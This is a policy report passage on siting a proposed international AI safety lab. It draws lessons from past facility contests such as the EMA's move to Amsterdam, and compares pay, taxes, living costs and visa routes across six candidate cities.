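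An advisory committee narrowly preferred South Africa to Australia as the site for the Square Kilometre Array. The member governments that had not bid then made the final decision and split the telescope, giving South Africa the dishes and Australia the low-frequency antennas. The split was workable because the two kinds of antenna do different work and each country was already building a smaller telescope that could contribute to the project.

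The table shows how long each contest lasted, including EMA's.

| Facility | Start of the contest | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Delegates begin to look at sites, May 1952 | October 1952 | 5 months |
| ITER | Partners deadlock over two sites, December 2003 | June 2005 | 18 months |
| European Spallation Source | Expert review of three sites, 2008 | May 2009 | About a year |
| Square Kilometre Array | Shortlist of two countries, 2006 | May 2012 | About 6 years |
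| EMA | EU leaders agree the rules, June 2017 | November 2017 | 5 months |

Only part of this time was delay. Astronomers spent most of the six years on design and site tests that they needed anyway, and the final argument over the committee's advice took only about three months. The spallation source's figure is too low, because an earlier attempt to build it had stalled in 2003 when no government was willing to host and pay for it. ITER's 18 months are the clearest case of delay, since construction could not start anywhere until the partners agreed. In AI, several generations of models would be released in that time.

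A safety lab could copy some of these consolation prizes. Computing is the most suitable, as ECMWF's data centre in Bologna suggests. A quota of research posts like Japan's would do much more harm at a safety lab than at ITER, where engineers from any of the partner countries could do most of the jobs. A lab that needs a few dozen people with rare skills should not reserve a fifth of its posts for one nationality or trade away the choice of its first director, on whom much of the early recruiting would depend.

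### The medicines agency's survey

EU agencies must be inside the Union, so EMA had to leave Britain after Brexit. Nineteen cities bid to host it. Mezher's *Decision on EMA Relocation Set for November, Council Agrees on Bidding Procedure* (2017) reported that EU leaders had agreed on a procedure in advance. The criteria were a building that would be ready on time, good transport, schools, access to jobs and health care for families, continuity of the agency's work, and a fair spread of EU agencies across the member states. Governments competed hard for what Medical Xpress' *Amsterdam wins battle to host EU medicines agency after Brexit* (2017) called one of the most prized spoils of Brexit. Ireland, for example, offered €78 million over ten years.

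EMA surveyed its staff in September 2017, once they could read all the bids. The response rate was 92%, and the expected staff loss ranged from 19% to 94% depending on the city (Mezher 2017, *EMA Warns of Major Staff Losses in HQ Relocation*). Center for Biosimilars' *EMA Reveals Its Relocation Wish List as European Commission Vote Nears* lists the cities at the top and bottom of the range.

| Share of staff likely to move | Candidate cities |
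|---|---|
| 65% or more | Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Milan, Vienna |
| 30% to 64% | Bonn, Brussels, Dublin, Lille, Porto, Stockholm |
| Less than 30% | Athens, Bratislava, Bucharest, Helsinki, Malta, Sofia, Warsaw, Zagreb |

These groups would have been hard to predict from each city's amenities. EMA (2017) also reviewed flights, schools and support for families. It rated Helsinki's flights to other European capitals "very good" and found enough international schools there, yet fewer than 30% of staff would have gone. Dublin has English-speaking schools, which should have appealed to families from London, but it missed the top group. Bratislava was among the worst cities for keeping staff, even though it was among the best for the building. A checklist of amenities would probably be even less useful for distinguishing between the six candidates for a safety lab.

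Family law may explain some of the differences. EMA pointed out that Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria had no registered partnerships, and that their governments would need to clarify the position of staff in same-sex couples. A lab in Singapore, which does not recognise such couples, would face the same question.

The survey also had a political purpose. EMA (2017) published the results two months before the vote. In the heading, the agency claimed that the future of public health in Europe was at stake, and it warned that it could no longer function if it lost too many staff. Staff who wanted Barcelona had a reason to say they would refuse Warsaw, even if they might have gone in the end. The highest predicted losses are therefore probably exaggerated, but nobody can check, because the agency moved to Amsterdam and only the prediction for that city could be compared with what happened.

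### The vote and the lot

In the first round, each government gave three points to its favourite city, two to its second choice and one to its third. RAPS, a society for people who work in health regulation, reported 25 points for Milan, 20 each for Amsterdam and Copenhagen, 15 for Bratislava and 12 for Barcelona. These numbers came from observers in Brussels because, as Baczynska noted in *Amsterdam to host EU drug agency in lucky-dip thriller*, the Council gave no official account of the voting.

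Only the top three cities went through, and all of them were in the group that staff liked best. The staff survey may not explain this result, although EMA's director thanked governments for taking continuity into account. Bratislava was the favourite before the vote, according to ANSA's *Amsterdam gets EMA* (2017), and finished only five points short of going through. A few more deals between diplomats could have sent the agency to a city where most of its staff said they would not live.

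Amsterdam and Milan then tied in the final with 13 votes each. Pharmaphorum's *Amsterdam wins EMA bid after nail-biting tie* (2017) reports that Slovakia refused to take part after Bratislava was eliminated, leaving 26 of the 27 eligible governments to vote and making a tie possible. Officials drew lots, and Amsterdam won. Later the same day, Paris beat Dublin by lot for the European Banking Authority, EUobserver (2017) reported.

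Choosing the city by lot did little damage to staffing, since at least 65% of EMA's staff had said they would move to either city. But Amsterdam had no permanent building ready, so the agency moved into a temporary one in March 2019 and moved again in January 2020. Bonn had dropped out after criticism that EMA would have to start in temporary rooms there, according to DW. Italy and Milan challenged the decision in court, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it had no power to review the decision.

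### How many people left

In a survey, 81% of European Medicines Agency (EMA) staff said they would move to Amsterdam, according to Fierce Biotech's *Brexit forces EMA to suspend tasks as job loss forecast jumps*. That implied a loss of 19%. By August 2018, EMA expected to lose about 30% of its staff, according to DutchNews' *Three in 10 EMA staff won’t move to Amsterdam* (2018). In December, EMA (2018) lowered the forecast to about 25%.

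The actual headcount fell 19%, from 901 at the end of 2018 to 730 the following October, according to BioCentury's *EMA looks to adapt to smaller workforce* (2019). The match with the survey is mostly a coincidence, because the survey asked whether people would move, while the headcount also reflects new recruits and people whose contracts ended for other reasons.

EMA's *Annual activity report 2019* (2020) gives enough detail to separate some of these groups. During 2019, 72 regular staff left and 102 joined, a net gain of 30. The workforce still shrank because 66 agency-worker assignments ended and only five began, and 47 trainees left without replacements. Many regular staff had probably resigned earlier, once they knew where the agency was going. pharmaphorum's *EMA counts the cost of Brexit in lost staff and narrower workload* reports that around 25% of staff opted out of the move. If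 that is right, about a third more people refused to move than had said they would refuse.

The survey was fairly accurate for one taken 18 months before the move, which suggests that stated intentions are worth collecting. A safety lab should expect a larger error from its own survey. EMA's staff already worked for the agency, and many would have had trouble finding similar work in London after Brexit. An AI researcher who says she would move to Zurich can change her mind and keep a well-paid job in San Francisco.

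Temporary remote work also helped EMA keep staff. Three months after the official move, EMA's *Highlights of Management Board meeting* (2019) reported that 464 of its 776 available staff had relocated and the other 312 were teleworking, mainly from London. When the arrangement ended that autumn, the workforce fell by 46, so most of the 312 probably moved, although new hires may have offset some departures. A safety lab could give recruits a similar period to finish a school year or sell a house. It should keep the period short for team leaders, who will have newcomers to train.

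### What the move cost

EMA protected its urgent work but cut back work that could wait. It recommended 66 new human medicines for approval in 2019, and its board was pleased with the continuity of its operations. But according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2018*, the agency stopped work on 143 guidelines and other guidance documents, suspended the publication of clinical data from new applications, and took a more passive role in setting international standards. Much of this was still on hold in late 2019, while applications for new human medicines were rising. *EMA Staff Losses Tick Up as Workload Increases* (Brennan, 2019) reports 63 applications in the first half of that year, up from 47 a year earlier.

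When the European Medicines Agency moved, it could put off new guidelines and keep assessing medicines by established methods. A safety lab would find it harder to protect itself this way, because its main work would be devising new methods. If it lost a quarter of its staff in a move, it would have few routine tasks to fall back on.

Most of the money for EMA's relocation went on its old building in London. EUobserver reported an estimate of €582.5 million for the whole move, of which about €429 million was the cost of ending the London lease early. The lease ran until 2039 and had no termination clause. EMA kept it and became a landlord in a country outside the EU, a role its board complained about. The EU is still paying for the building, and added €37.5 million to EMA's budget for it between 2024 and 2026, according to Eunews (2026).

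A safety lab could avoid this by using a building that the host state owns, or by signing a lease that it can end if the host leaves the organisation. The precaution matters in all six cities, since any government can withdraw from a treaty. Moving is so disruptive that the founders should treat their first choice of city as nearly permanent, even if the agreement allows them to change it.

### Choosing a site for a lab of people

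Technical scoring is good at ruling out unsuitable sites but much less useful for choosing among the rest. All three candidate sites for the spallation source passed, for example. Scores can also mislead when they combine unlike things. In an average, Bratislava's excellent building could have offset the loss of most of EMA's staff. For a lab that depends on people, the ability to recruit should be a minimum standard that every candidate has to meet, however good its building.

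The advantage of political bargaining is that governments that have argued for a site and won something from the deal are more likely to keep paying. But ITER's partners took 18 months to reach a bargain, and the winners gave up staff posts, among other concessions. Bargaining also favours countries with the most to trade in other areas, whether or not researchers want to live in those countries.

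A lottery is quick and free, and it would be a sensible way to break a tie between two cities that both meet the standard, but using one to choose among all the bidders would be reckless. Drawing one of EMA's 19 candidate cities at random would have given officials a 42% chance of picking a city to which fewer than 30% of staff would move.

Open bidding brings in money that a lab could spend on researchers. Suppose a government offered the lab the €7.8 million a year that Ireland offered EMA, and each researcher cost €250,000 a year to employ. The offer would pay for 31 extra researchers, a large gain for a lab of 200. But it would not make up for losing the lab's ten best team leaders, who might be impossible to replace at any price. Bidding also encourages governments to promise measurable things, such as floor space and free rent, because nobody can promise that a particular researcher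 will come.

The EU has since changed its method. In 2024, it chose Frankfurt for its new anti-money-laundering authority after public hearings with all nine candidate cities and a joint vote by the European Parliament and the member states. Hearings let voters question weak promises before voting. A safety lab could hold hearings too, with its director and first team leaders among those asking questions.

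The best procedure for the lab would combine these methods in a fixed order. The founding governments would first agree on the rules and a deadline, before any of them announced a bid. They would then appoint the director and survey the researchers the lab most wants to hire. Cities where too few of those researchers would accept a job would drop out. The rest would make binding offers of money, premises and computing, and the members would vote, with a lottery to break a tie.

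EMA surveyed its own staff, but a new lab would have to decide whom to survey. A survey of people already in the field would favour the San Francisco Bay Area and London, which is a fair result if the lab intends to hire mainly from that group. If it plans to train many newcomers, it should also survey promising doctoral students in Europe, Canada and Asia, who may have fewer ties to either place. It should count the two groups' answers separately, because a city that attracts forty students but no experienced leader would still be unsuitable.

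The choice of voters is also difficult. The Square Kilometre Array left the final decision to members that had not bid, which prevented bidders from voting for themselves. If all six possible host states joined the safety lab and bid for it, the same rule would exclude the United States, Britain, France and Canada, which might be paying most of the costs and may not accept being excluded. A weaker rule could let bidders vote for any city except their own. Slovakia's boycott suggests that members should also agree in advance that a government that refuses to vote can't stop the others from reaching a result.

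## Pay, tax and living costs in the six cities

The choice of city affects how much researchers have left after tax, rent and childcare, and how much each researcher costs the governments that fund the lab. Both amounts depend more on whether the lab pays government salaries or AI-company salaries.

### Public pay and company pay

A 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute (AISI), *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes the institute as the world's largest and best-funded team working to understand advanced AI risks, so its salaries are a fair guide to what a well-supported public lab can offer. AISI has five levels of technical pay, from Level 3 to Level 7. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* gives the pay for Levels 3 and 4, AISI's *Research Scientist* for Levels 5 and 6, and IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* for Level 7.

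More than half of the top salary is a "technical talent allowance", paid on top of a civil-service base of £68,770. The AI Security Institute says staff can spend the allowance like any other pay. Without the allowance, a Level 5 scientist would earn £55,805. That is not much more than the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offers for a one-year research engineering post.

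Anthropic pays far more. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, its advertisement for safety researchers in London, lists a salary of 260,000 to 370,000, presumably in pounds. Built In's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, for a London post on how models improve with scale, goes up to £630,000. In Zurich, IamExpat's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026) lists the same range as an Anthropic advertisement on the site of Index Ventures, a venture-capital firm. These figures exclude the company shares that Anthropic also gives its staff.

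| Employer and city | Advertised annual pay | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, London | £45,505–51,241 | $61,000–69,000 |
| AISI, Levels 3 and 4, London | £65,000–95,000 | $87,000–127,000 |
| AISI, Levels 5 and 6, London | £105,000–135,000 | $140,000–180,000 |
| AISI, Level 7, London | £145,000 | $194,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment science, London | £260,000–370,000 | $348,000–495,000 |
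| Anthropic, pre-training, Zurich | CHF 280,000–680,000 | $358,000–868,000 |

The lowest salary in Anthropic's London range is twice the midpoint of AISI's Level 6 range. AISI has hired people from OpenAI and Google, so some researchers will accept a large pay cut for public work. But someone with a mortgage based on a company salary may be unable to take one, even if they like the lab's mission.

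Anthropic's pay also changes little between cities. The bottom of its range is 3% higher in Zurich than in London. In two undated advertisements, Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for one research post and the equivalent of $334,000 to $361,000 for a similar post paid in pounds. A lab in London or Zurich would therefore face roughly the same competing offers as one in San Francisco. Competition may be weaker in Montreal, where frontier companies employ fewer people, but a good researcher there can still apply for a job in California.

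### What the cost-of-living indices measure

The United Nations adjusts its professional staff's pay so that the same grade buys about the same standard of living everywhere. The International Civil Service Commission's *Consolidated Post Adjustment Circular* (2026) gives the index used for this in March 2026 as 184.9 for Switzerland, 181.0 for San Francisco, 177.4 for Britain, 165.0 for Singapore, 151.3 for Paris and 137.1 for Montreal. By this measure, Zurich is 35% more expensive than Montreal. The San Francisco figure is less reliable than the others because the commission just multiplies New York's index by 1.0234.

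Statistics Canada's *Canadian Foreign Post Indexes* (2026), which is used to set living allowances for Canadian officials abroad, gives a different order. With Ottawa at 100, Bern and Geneva score 165, Singapore 162, London 147, San Francisco 142 and Paris 132. San Francisco is well below Singapore here but well above it in the UN index. Housing probably explains much of the difference, because Canada deals with its diplomats' housing separately and high rents are a large part of why San Francisco is expensive.

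Indices for expatriates can overstate what a locally hired researcher would spend. They usually assume that people keep much of their old way of life, with imported food, perhaps a car, and a flat at the current market rent. This can matter a lot in Singapore, where cars are extremely expensive but public transport and simple restaurant meals are cheap. Mercer's *Hong Kong remains most expensive city in the world for international employees* ranked Singapore second in 2024. NDTV's *Forget New York, This City Was Just Named The World's Most Expensive* reports that Singapore is 14th in a 2026 ranking by Numbeo, a website that collects prices from its users. Some of the gap arises because Numbeo's ranking leaves out rent, but a researcher who stays for ten years and shops where the neighbours do will also spend less than Mercer's figures suggest.

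Exchange rates affect these indices too. The UN adds a percentage to base pay in each city. In Paris, that percentage rose from 54.6 in March 2026 to 56.7 in April, according to the International Civil Service Commission. Parisian prices can't have risen that much in a month, so the cause is probably a change in the euro's value against the dollar. A lab that receives contributions in one currency and pays salaries in another would also be exposed to exchange-rate changes.

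### One salary in six cities

Suppose the lab pays a researcher $200,000 a year, slightly more than AISI pays at its top level. The researcher has moved from abroad with a partner and a two-year-old. The partner is looking for work and has no income yet, and the child goes to a nursery full-time.

In London, $200,000 is £149,600 at the UN's March exchange rate. Income tax takes about £53,500 and National Insurance, the main social charge, about £5,000. That leaves £91,000, or $122,000. Rent for a three-bedroom flat takes $65,000 of this and the nursery $28,000, so the family has $29,000 for everything else.

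The table repeats these steps for the other cities, in thousands of dollars a year. The rents for Zurich and San Francisco, $6,285 and $6,071 a month, come from Deutsche Bank's 2026 survey, summarised in Plus Relocation's *What the 2026 Mapping the World's Prices report means for global mobility*. The other rents, the nursery fees and the taxes are rounded estimates based on ordinary local prices and rules, so differences of a few thousand dollars mean little. The second column includes health insurance for Zurich and San Francisco, where families normally pay premiums.

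| City | Tax and social charges | Rent | Childcare | Left over | Left over if pay is tax-exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 24 | 70 | 14 | 92 | 116 |
| Montreal | 80 | 28 | 2 | 90 | 170 |
| Paris | 67 | 44 | 12 | 77 | 144 |
| San Francisco | 57 | 73 | 30 | 40 | 97 |
| Zurich | 53 | 75 | 40 | 32 | 85 |
| London | 78 | 65 | 28 | 29 | 107 |

The family would have about three times as much left over in Singapore or Montreal as in London. Singapore has high rents but low taxes. Montreal has high taxes, but housing is cheap and nurseries are heavily subsidised. London has both high taxes and high rents. A smaller flat would save money in every city but would not change the ranking, which stays the same if all six rents are a third lower.

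The child's age matters more, because nursery fees end when school starts. That would save the family $40,000 a year in Zurich but only $2,000 in Montreal. In Singapore costs may rise, because foreign children have limited access to public schools. If the family paid $30,000 a year for an international school there, it would have less left over than in Montreal or Paris. The Montreal and Paris figures depend on the family finding a subsidised nursery place, and new arrivals might have to wait for one.

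Zurich ranks low in the table, which gives the researcher the same salary in every city, but near the top of surveys that use local salaries, because salaries in Zurich are very high. Deutsche Bank's *Mapping the World's Prices* (2025) ranked Geneva, Zurich and San Francisco highest for average pay after tax, with London 17th and Paris 22nd. Bloomberg's *Zurich Ranks Top in Disposable Income Poll Despite $7 Coffees* reports that in the bank's 2026 survey, Zurich came first for a couple with two incomes who rent a three-bedroom flat.

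According to the surveys, a partner with an ordinary local job would earn much more in Zurich than in Paris, if their visa allows them to work. Zurich could be among the best of the six cities for a couple with two careers. But Swiss researchers also expect Swiss pay, so $200,000 is a less generous offer from the lab in Zurich than in Paris.

### What a tax exemption changes

The host state may agree by treaty to exempt the lab's staff from income tax and national social charges. The last column of the table shows the result. Montreal comes first, and Singapore drops to third because there is little tax to remove. London rises from last to fourth, and Zurich falls to last. Staff would still pay into the lab's own pension and health schemes, but the order would not change if everyone paid the same share of salary.

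The exemption also closes much of the gap with company pay. A Level 6 scientist at AISI on £130,000 keeps about £81,000 after tax, and an Anthropic researcher on £260,000 keeps about £150,000. If the £130,000 were tax-free, the gap would shrink from about £69,000 to about £20,000. Anthropic's shares would still make its offer better, possibly much better, but the difference in monthly pay would no longer determine whether a family could afford to live in London.

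The exemption is a contribution to the lab from the host government, which gives up tax revenue, so a host with high taxes, such as Britain or Canada, can contribute more than Singapore. The exemption would help least in San Francisco if the lab hired mostly Americans there, because the United States generally taxes its citizens on pay from international organisations.

### The wage bill for 200 people

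The two pay systems produce very different wage bills. In the first column below, the lab copies the UN by paying an average base of $90,000, free of tax, and raising it by the UN's March 2026 percentage for each location: 90.5% in Switzerland, 79.7% in San Francisco, 77.9% in Britain, 67.7% in Singapore, 54.6% in Paris and 37.7% in Montreal. In the second column, everyone earns a taxable $200,000 and the lab pays the usual employer contributions, which are again estimates.

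| City | Tax-free pay on the UN system | Taxable salary of $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich | $34.3 million | $44 million |
| San Francisco | $32.3 million | $47 million |
| London | $32.0 million | $46 million |
| Singapore | $30.2 million | $40 million |
| Paris | $27.8 million | $59 million |
| Montreal | $24.8 million | $43 million |

Paris is the second-cheapest city under the first system and by far the most expensive under the second, because French employer contributions add nearly half to a salary of this size. A lab in Paris would need an exemption from those contributions more than a lab anywhere else. France partly exempts newcomers from income tax, but that does not reduce what the employer pays.

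Under the UN system, a lab in Zurich would cost $9.5 million (about €8.2 million) a year more than one in Montreal. Ireland offered the European Medicines Agency €7.8 million a year, so a similarly generous host could cover almost the whole difference. The UN system is an imperfect guide for the lab because it adjusts pay for local prices but not for local job offers. In San Francisco it would pay an average of about $162,000 tax-free, while a frontier company there may offer twice that before tax, plus shares.

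Pay policy makes a larger difference than location, as the Centre for Future Generations' budget shows. In a footnote to their plan, Juijn and colleagues assume an average staff cost of €500,000 a year for 3,000 people, or €4.5 billion over three years. They don't name a city or explain how they arrived at the €500,000 figure. In London, €500,000 (about £431,000) would cover an average salary of around £375,000 plus employer National Insurance, which is slightly above the top of Anthropic's range for alignment researchers. In Paris, it would cover a salary of only about €345,000.

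An average of €500,000 per person is very high for a whole institution, because the 3,000 staff would include administrators and technicians as well as leading scientists. At AISI's Level 6 pay, each person in London would cost about €172,000 a year, and the three-year total would be about €1.6 billion. The €500,000 figure makes sense if CFG expects to outbid companies for nearly everyone or wants a large margin for error. The difference over three years is less than a tenth of the €31.5 billion budget, most of which is for chips and buildings.

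The choice of which pay level to match would also dominate the budget of a 200-person safety lab. In London, the annual wage bill would be about €34 million if average pay matched AISI's Level 6, €69 million if it matched the bottom of Anthropic's range, and €100 million if it matched CFG's figure. The €66 million difference between the lowest and highest of these is about eight times the difference between Montreal and Zurich under the UN system.

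The lab could pay the higher rate to only some of its staff. If it kept most salaries near AISI's level and paid an extra £130,000 to each of its 20 most important researchers, the extra pay would cost about £3 million ($4 million) a year in London, less than half of what the lab would save by choosing Montreal over Zurich. Unequal pay could cause resentment, and the members might object to salaries far above those of their own senior officials.

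## Visa routes for researchers and their families

Immigration law determines how soon a foreign researcher can start work and whether her partner can work too. A treaty can give the lab's own staff a separate immigration route, but the lab would still need ordinary visas for anyone it hired before the treaty took effect, and perhaps for visiting students and grant holders afterwards.

How easily a researcher can move depends on their passport. EU citizens can work in Paris without a visa, and an agreement between Switzerland and the EU makes Zurich almost as easy for them. British researchers lost both rights after Brexit, and EU citizens now need a visa to move to London. Most Indian researchers need permission to work in all six cities, and Interface estimates that India accounts for more than 16% of the world's AI workforce.

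| Host country | Senior researcher | Recent PhD | Annual cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | O-1A visa, then EB-1A | H-1B visa | None on the O-1A; 85,000 on the H-1B, with exemptions |
| Britain | Global Talent visa | Global Talent visa | None |
| France | Talent permit | Talent permit for researchers | None |
| Canada | Global Talent Stream | Global Talent Stream | None |
| Switzerland | Residence permit for specialists | The same permit | 4,500, plus 4,000 short-term permits |
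| Singapore | Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass | Employment Pass | None |

### The American visas for top scientists

The O-1A is for people with "extraordinary ability" in science and some other fields. An applicant needs a major international prize or evidence that meets at least three of eight criteria, such as original contributions of major significance, experience judging other people's work, and a high salary. An official then considers the whole record. The government promises a response within 15 working days for a fee of about $3,000. The visa lasts up to three years, and the holder can extend it.

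Many senior machine-learning researchers could pass this test, because reviewing conference papers counts as judging and a widely used method can count as a major contribution. Someone with a new PhD and two good papers might not pass.

The EB-1A has a similar test but leads directly to a green card, which gives permanent residence. A researcher can apply for it without an employer. However, people born in any one country can normally receive no more than about 7% of the employment-based and family-based green cards in a year, and qualified EB-1A applicants born in India have recently waited around three years. A British citizen born in Delhi joins the same queue, unless she is married to someone born in a country without a queue.

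A green card lets the whole family work, but an O-1A holder's spouse can't work in the United States without getting a separate visa. A couple may therefore prefer the H-1B, which is less prestigious but gives the spouse a way to get a work permit.

### The H-1B and the $100,000 payment

The H-1B, the main American visa for foreign professionals with a degree, normally lasts up to six years. Congress allows 85,000 new ones a year, including 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. Employers enter candidates in a lottery each March for $215 per person, according to Cozen O’Connor's *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced*, and the winners can start in October. Someone the lab made an offer to in May would have to wait 17 months to start, even if she won a place in her first lottery.

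The 2026 lottery had about two and a half registrations for every place and was the first to favour higher salaries. Each candidate now gets between one and four entries, depending on wage level, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The levels compare a salary with local pay for the same occupation, so a public salary that looks generous elsewhere could earn fewer entries in the San Francisco Bay Area.

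Universities and nonprofit or government research organisations don't have to use the lottery. An international lab might not qualify automatically, because the American rules define a government research organisation as a federal, state or local body. It could set up an American nonprofit or, as Zhang and colleagues propose, place its staff at a university. Their plan therefore has a recruitment advantage separate from academic independence. But the Department of Homeland Security put a revision of these exemptions on its regulatory agenda in 2025, so the lab could not count on keeping the advantage.

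In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker abroad. Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* reports that the order did not generally apply to people already in the United States on student visas, or to standard renewals. Employers could ask for an exception in the national interest, but the Immigration Policy Tracking Project quotes official guidance that these would be "extraordinarily rare". To grant one, the government had to find, among other things, that no American worker was available for the job.

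The order, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to exempt from the payment everyone who works for a particular company or in a particular industry. If the American government wanted to host the lab, it could probably exempt all the lab's recruits with one decision, though a later government could withdraw the exemption just as easily.

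Courts have disagreed about whether the payment is lawful. National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) explains that a judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but a court in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026. The Massachusetts court held that the payment was really a tax and that the president's power over immigration did not include imposing taxes. An appeals court declined in July to suspend that ruling.

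Trump extended the order in September 2026 for another year, and a second court, in California, blocked it at the end of that month. By late October, the immigration service had begun approving petitions without the payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*. But NDTV Profit's *US Begins Clearing H-1B Petitions Without $100,000 Fee* reports that some expedited petitions were still pending after the 15-day deadline. The government has appealed both rulings. It says it will collect the payment if the courts lift their orders, according to Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment*.

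In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a permanent fee of $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the cap. This would include petitions for students already in the United States, to whom the first payment doesn't apply. It would exclude petitions that are exempt from the cap, partly because many of those come from nonprofit and government research organisations.

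A nonprofit lab would therefore avoid the new fee, but if the government won its appeals, the lab would owe the $100,000 charge for each recruit from abroad, or $5 million for fifty recruits. A lab subject to the cap could owe both charges, a total of $203,265 for one person. Neither charge applies at present, and employers usually pay about $2,000 to $5,000 in fees for an H-1B.

### Britain's Global Talent visa

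Britain's Global Talent visa suits both senior scientists and promising newcomers. Applicants can qualify through a research post at an approved institution, a recognised fellowship or a grant from an approved funder. They can also ask a body such as the Royal Society to review their record, either as established leaders or as people with exceptional promise. The visa has no annual cap, and holders can change employers without applying again.

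The review takes about two to eight weeks, depending on the route, and the visa decision usually takes another three weeks. The researcher's partner can do almost any job. The researcher can apply for permanent residence after three years, but the partner normally has to wait five. In November 2025, the government proposed doubling the usual wait for other workers to ten years while keeping the three-year route for Global Talent holders.

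The main drawback is the cost. The application costs about £770 per person, and each adult must also pay a health surcharge of £1,035 for every year of the visa, in advance. Five-year visas for a couple would cost nearly £12,000.

Britain refunds these costs for a small number of people. The £54 million Global Talent Fund, launched in 2025, helps selected universities and institutes pay for researchers' relocation. In January 2026, the Treasury also promised to reimburse visa fees for some specialists in fields such as AI. But the lab could pay these costs itself. Five-year visas for 100 foreign couples would cost about £240,000 a year, less than 1% of the London wage bill at AISI's Level 6 pay.

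If Britain hosted the lab, the government could add it to the list of approved institutions, which would let many of its senior recruits use the faster route. A recent PhD graduate would still need a suitable post, grant or fellowship, or a strong enough record to pass the review.

### The French and Canadian routes

France offers researchers a talent permit that lasts up to four years and costs a few hundred euros. The applicant needs at least a master's degree and a hosting agreement with an approved research organisation, so the government would have to approve the lab first. There is no cap on the number of permits, and the employer doesn't have to advertise the job to French candidates. The researcher's husband or wife gets a matching permit with the right to work.

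Senior researchers can use the same permit or one of the talent permits for well-paid employees. After five years, the family can apply for a ten-year resident card, but since January 2026 most applicants have had to show intermediate French. That level would be hard to reach for someone who works all day in English, unless the employer pays for lessons and allows time for them.

Canada's Global Talent Stream is a faster version of the usual process for hiring foreign workers. An employer can use it to fill a job on a list of technical occupations in short supply, or to hire a specialist whom an approved organisation has referred. The employer pays C$1,000 for each post and promises something in return, such as training for Canadians. The government aims to assess the job within two weeks and can often process the work permit in about two more weeks.

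Canada tightened its rules for workers' families in January 2025, but the partner of someone in a highly skilled job can still get an open work permit, which allows work for almost any employer. The senior researcher's and the recent PhD's jobs should both count as highly skilled.

Immigration is more complicated in Montreal than in Toronto because Quebec has its own immigration powers. The lab would need approval from the province as well as the federal government, which adds time. Quebec also selects its own skilled permanent residents and usually expects them to speak good French. A researcher could avoid the French requirement by moving to another province, but she would then have to leave the lab.

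In July 2023, Canada offered up to 10,000 open work permits to people on American H-1B visas, and in its November 2025 budget the government promised them an accelerated pathway. Such a pathway could help a Montreal lab hire Indian researchers who are already in California, but not those who are still in India.

### Swiss quotas and the June vote

Switzerland is the only one of the six that caps its main route for recent PhDs from outside Europe and does not exempt research bodies. The national quota for 2026 is 4,500 longer-term residence permits and 4,000 short-term permits for workers from outside Europe, with a separate quota for British citizens. An employer must show that it could not find a suitable person in Switzerland or the EU, and must pay the usual local salary. The canton and the federal government must both approve the permit, which can take two or three months.

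The quota is probably a smaller obstacle than the search for a European candidate. Hiring 50 people a year from outside Europe would take about 1% of the longer-term permits, and employers have left some permits unused in recent years. The search is likely to be a particular problem when the lab wants to hire a recent PhD whose skills look ordinary on paper. Graduates of Swiss universities can be exempt from it if their work is of high scientific or economic interest, so an Indian researcher with a doctorate from ETH would have a much easier time than one with a doctorate from Delhi.

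The spouse of someone with a residence permit can work anywhere in the country. The spouse of someone on a short-term permit needs separate permission to work. Most people from outside Europe wait ten years for permanent residence, or five if they speak the local language well enough and are otherwise well integrated.

In June 2026, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to keep the population below ten million until 2050, by 54.79% to 45.21% (Donmez, 2026, *Nearly 55% Swiss voters reject 10M population cap initiative*). The country has about 9.1 million people, and the government had warned that the cap could force it to end free movement with the EU. Without free movement, a lab in Zurich would have lost its easiest source of foreign staff.

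The city of Zurich voted 75.9% against the population cap, according to IamExpat's *SVP’s “No 10 million Switzerland!” initiative fails in referendum vote*. That is reassuring for foreign researchers, but the rules are national, and a swing of five percentage points across the country would have given the proposal a majority of votes. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, which sponsored the proposal (Wong Sak Hoi and Bradley, 2026, *Swiss voters reject proposal to cap population at ten million*), won a similar vote in 2014, when voters narrowly approved limits on immigration. The EU then restricted Switzerland's part in its research programme for more than two years. A lab in Zurich would face that risk every few years.

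### Singapore's two passes

Singapore's visa process is fast for researchers but awkward for their partners. To get an Employment Pass, a candidate must earn at least S$5,600 a month and score 40 points under a system called COMPASS. The minimum salary is higher for older candidates. Salary and qualifications can supply all 40 points, but COMPASS also gives points for hiring from a mix of countries, for employing Singaporeans and for skills in short supply, which include AI. The lab would usually have to advertise the job locally for two weeks before applying. The fees are about S$330, and the government decides most online applications within ten working days.

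The holder's spouse can live in Singapore but generally needs a separate work pass to take a job. A software engineer with a local job offer may get one in only a few weeks. A teacher or nurse may find it harder, and a freelance writer may not qualify.

The Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass avoids this problem. It lasts five years, lets the holder change jobs freely and allows the partner to work with only a letter of consent. Applicants usually qualify by earning S$30,000 a month, or about $280,000 a year, which is well above what a public lab would pay most people. Researchers with outstanding achievements can qualify without that salary, so the pass suits the lab's leaders much better than its newcomers.

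Singapore has no fixed wait for permanent residence, and the government does not publish how it weighs applications. Sons who become permanent residents through their parents normally have to do national service.

### One couple in six cities

Suppose the lab offers $200,000 a year to an Indian citizen who has just finished a machine-learning PhD in Mumbai. Her husband, also Indian, is a software engineer who wants to keep working. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume complete paperwork and no long security checks.

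| City | Her likely route | Offer to first day | Can he work? | Permanent residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | H-1B outside the cap | 2–6 months | After a green-card petition succeeds | Probably over ten years |
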